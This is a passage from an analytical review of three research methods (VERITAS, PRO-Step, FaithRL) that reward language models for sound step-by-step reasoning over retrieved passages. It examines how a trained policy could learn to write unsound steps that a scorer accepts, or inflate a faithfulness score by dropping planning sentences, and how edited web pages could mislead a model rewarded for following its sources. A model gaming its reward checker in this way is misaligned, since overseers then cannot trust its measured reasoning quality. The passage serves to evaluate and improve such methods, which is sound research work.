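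The paper also counts some answers as wrong even though the model didn't make them up. One test question asks where Henri Christophe and other slaves held the uprising that led to the founding of a free state. The researchers made it unanswerable by removing the passage that names Saint-Domingue. The GRPO model answered "Haiti", the country's later name. This is imprecise, but the paper counts it as a hallucination. The prompt allows the model to use its own knowledge, but the scoring penalises it for doing so when the question is unanswerable.

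A search system faces a harder decision than FaithRL's model. If it finds no birthplace, the fact may be missing from the collection or the query may have been poor, so it has to decide whether to search again before deciding whether to decline to answer. FaithRL's experiments don't involve that choice.

### Sounder reasoning or a better score

Researchers often measure the effect of step rewards with the same scorer, or the same criteria, that they used in training. A little arithmetic shows why this can mislead. Suppose a share $s$ of steps is sound, and the scorer wrongly rejects a share $m$ of the sound steps and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the unsound ones. The measured share of sound steps is

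$$s(1-m) + (1-s)f$$

If $s$ is 0.6 and both error rates are 0.1, the measured share is 0.58. If the policy then learns to write unsound steps that the scorer accepts, so that $f$ rises to 0.4, the measured share rises to 0.70 although the reasoning is no sounder.

The developers' human checks give some reason for trust, because people agreed with the VERITAS scorer and PRO-Step's labeller in most cases. But the checks tested the labels used to build the training signal, so they estimate the error rates before a policy could exploit the errors, and $f$ could be much higher afterwards.

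The formula also gives some support to PRO-Step. If the error rates are the same for the two systems being compared, the measured improvement is the real one multiplied by $1-m-f$, so a true gain of ten points would appear as eight in the example. Ordinary labelling noise is therefore unlikely to have created the large gap in flawed-but-correct answers between PRO-Step and its version without a PRM. The errors would have to favour PRO-Step, which is possible because its policy learned indirectly from the same labeller.

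FaithRL's most striking result has the same weakness. The share of supported sentences rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, but didn't rise meaningfully with GRPO or with TruthRL, a method that penalises wrong answers but doesn't score steps. Gui and colleagues counted these sentences on the training questions, apparently with the same verifier that set the weights. They don't report comparing its verdicts with human labels.

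A model could also achieve such a rise in the supported share by writing fewer plans and restatements, which the verifier is instructed to mark as unsupported even when they are reasonable. Suppose a model writes ten sentences, of which five are supported, four are plans and one is an error. If it stops writing the plans, the supported share rises from 50% to 83%, even though the error remains.

The paper's mathematics tests fit this explanation to some extent. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, FaithRL wrote 2,098 sentences and the GRPO model wrote 3,191. FaithRL wrote fewer supported sentences, 1,098 against 1,441, but the number of unsupported ones fell by a larger proportion, so the supported share rose from 45.2% to 52.3%. FaithRL also solved more of the problems, 53.6% against 46.6%.

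However, after FaithRL training, Gui and colleagues found fewer trajectories that were strictly faithful from beginning to end. They counted these on MuSiQue-Full to check the assumptions behind their theory, and among 39,876 questions the number fell from 14,355 to 10,208. Meanwhile, the number of trajectories that used all the necessary evidence rose from 10,288 to 15,392. The trained model seems to have found more of the evidence it needed while also making at least one unsupported claim in more of its trajectories. This check and the sentence count evidently use different criteria, and the paper doesn't discuss the drop. Still, the drop is a reason not to treat 82.5% as a general measure of faithfulness.

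Among trajectories that passed the strict faithfulness check, 89.5% avoided a wrong answer before training and 96.1% did after training. Faithful reasoning is therefore a useful sign that an answer is safe to accept, provided that someone can reliably identify it.

One of the paper's own examples shows how hard that can be. The question asks which song on Coolio's greatest hits album samples Stevie Wonder. One passage says that the album's songs come from his first three albums, one of which is called *Gangsta's Paradise*. FaithRL's model misreads this as saying that the song "Gangsta's Paradise" is on the compilation, and gives the right answer. The GRPO model declines to answer on the grounds that no passage places the song there. Gui and colleagues present FaithRL's reasoning as fully valid, but it is a flawed trajectory that reaches a correct answer, like B. A verifier that compares claims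 with a list of true facts is likely to miss this error, because the claim is true even though the passages don't support it.

The paper's main measure, the truthful helpfulness score, is also closely tied to the training reward. It equals

$$C - \frac{x_0}{y_0}H$$

where $C$ and $H$ are the shares of correct and wrong responses after training. The average reward is this score multiplied by $y_0$, so FaithRL trains directly on the measure that the paper uses to rank systems. With Qwen's average starting rates of 67.8% and 16.2%, one extra point of wrong answers cancels 4.2 points of correct ones. FaithRL scores 51.8 and GRPO 22.5, almost entirely because FaithRL gives fewer wrong answers. It is reasonable to train for the result one wants, but the size of this lead depends on an exchange rate that users may not share.

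### New questions and unreliable sources

FaithRL does well on new questions similar to those it was trained on. It was trained only on MuSiQue-Full, and with Qwen2.5-7B it gave wrong answers to 8.0% of HotpotQA questions and 7.9% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, compared with 14.8% and 13.1% for GRPO. VERITAS transferred less evenly. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it strengthened the link from thought to answer but barely changed how often thoughts used the retrieved passages.

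FaithRL also outperformed the GRPO model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, solving 86.9% of them compared with 72.3%. The share of steps that were faithful rose from 72.7% with GRPO to 79.5% with FaithRL in correct solutions, but fell from 55.4% to 42.6% in wrong ones. The paper concludes that the gain came from better reasoning and not from luck. The reasoning behind correct answers did improve, but by less than half as much as the paper suggests. It reports that faithful steps within correct solutions rose from 52.3% to 68.3%, but those are percentages of all steps, including steps in wrong solutions, so they rise whenever the model solves more problems.

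Neither result concerns new sources, because the question sets all draw on Wikipedia and the mathematics problems come with no documents. The experiments on VERITAS, PRO-Step and FaithRL include no false or manipulated passages, although FaithRL does remove some passages.

This gap matters because rewarding a system for following the passages could make it easier to mislead. Suppose somebody edits the director's page to give Sweden as the birthplace. If the policy answers "Sweden", a scorer that checks only the passages should rate the step as sound. If the policy instead rejects the page because it learned in training that the director is Norwegian, its claim would have no support in the passages. PRO-Step's labeller would have the reference answer as a clue that something was wrong, but the trained scorer would not.

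An outcome reward has the opposite effect, because it penalizes the wrong answer "Sweden". But it can do so only if training includes altered pages, and these systems train on ordinary Wikipedia text. FaithRL's method could easily be extended by adding false passages to the training data. Its verifier compares claims with true statements instead of with the supplied passages, so a sentence copied from a false passage would count as unsupported.

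A test could give each question to the policy twice, once with the original page and once with an altered one, and count how often the answer changes. Comparing policies trained with and without step rewards would show whether the rewards help or hurt. The test should include some questions with a second, unaltered source, since a system that distrusts every page would also be useless. Kim and colleagues have released PRO-Step's policy, scorer and training data, so outside researchers could run much of this test without repeating the labelling.

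### Harmful searches

A trajectory can be harmful even if each step is sound. If a user wants to track someone without their consent, the policy can write precise queries, read the pages correctly and give a well-supported answer. Nothing in PRO-Step's criteria or the faithfulness checks in VERITAS and FaithRL would lower the scores of these steps.

Developers need a separate reward for safety. *SafeSearch* (2025) proposes rewarding each safe search query and penalising each unsafe one, in addition to rewarding the final response for safety and usefulness. Scoring queries makes sense because a system may collect dangerous material before it writes a harmless answer or a refusal. But this requires a judge that recognises harm, and even if it worked, it would not show that the system's reasoning is sound.

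### Whether users can act on it

A user has to decide whether to accept an answer, check it or look elsewhere. FaithRL makes this decision somewhat easier by declining more questions, which helps even a user who reads none of the reasoning. When half of the questions are unanswerable, about 83% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 73% for GRPO.

Verdicts on individual steps could help further, but how much depends on how many of PRO-Step's 1,026 wrong answers followed a flawed step, which Kim and colleagues don't report. PRO-Step gave 347 right answers without a flawed step. If 80% of the wrong answers followed a flawed step, an answer with no flagged step would be right 63% of the time, about twice the overall rate of 32%. If only 40% did, it would be right 36% of the time, and the absence of flags would give the user almost no information. Even the 63% figure assumes that users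 receive verdicts as good as those of the labeller, which had the reference answer.

The VERITAS, PRO-Step and FaithRL papers report no user trials and no experiments in medicine or law. Gui and colleagues name healthcare and law as areas that could benefit from their method. Zhou and colleagues caution that their rewards may work differently in medical question answering or company search, where evidence takes other forms. The medical scorers discussed earlier, such as Med-PRM, were tested on benchmark questions, and better results there don't show that a doctor would make better decisions with the system.

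A useful trial would give people questions from their own field and let them use either an outcome-trained system or a step-trained one, with or without showing them the scorer's verdicts. The researchers would record how often people accepted right answers, how often they rejected wrong ones and how long they took. The trial would also need to include wrong answers with convincing reasoning, because a system that writes better explanations could lead people to accept more of its mistakes.
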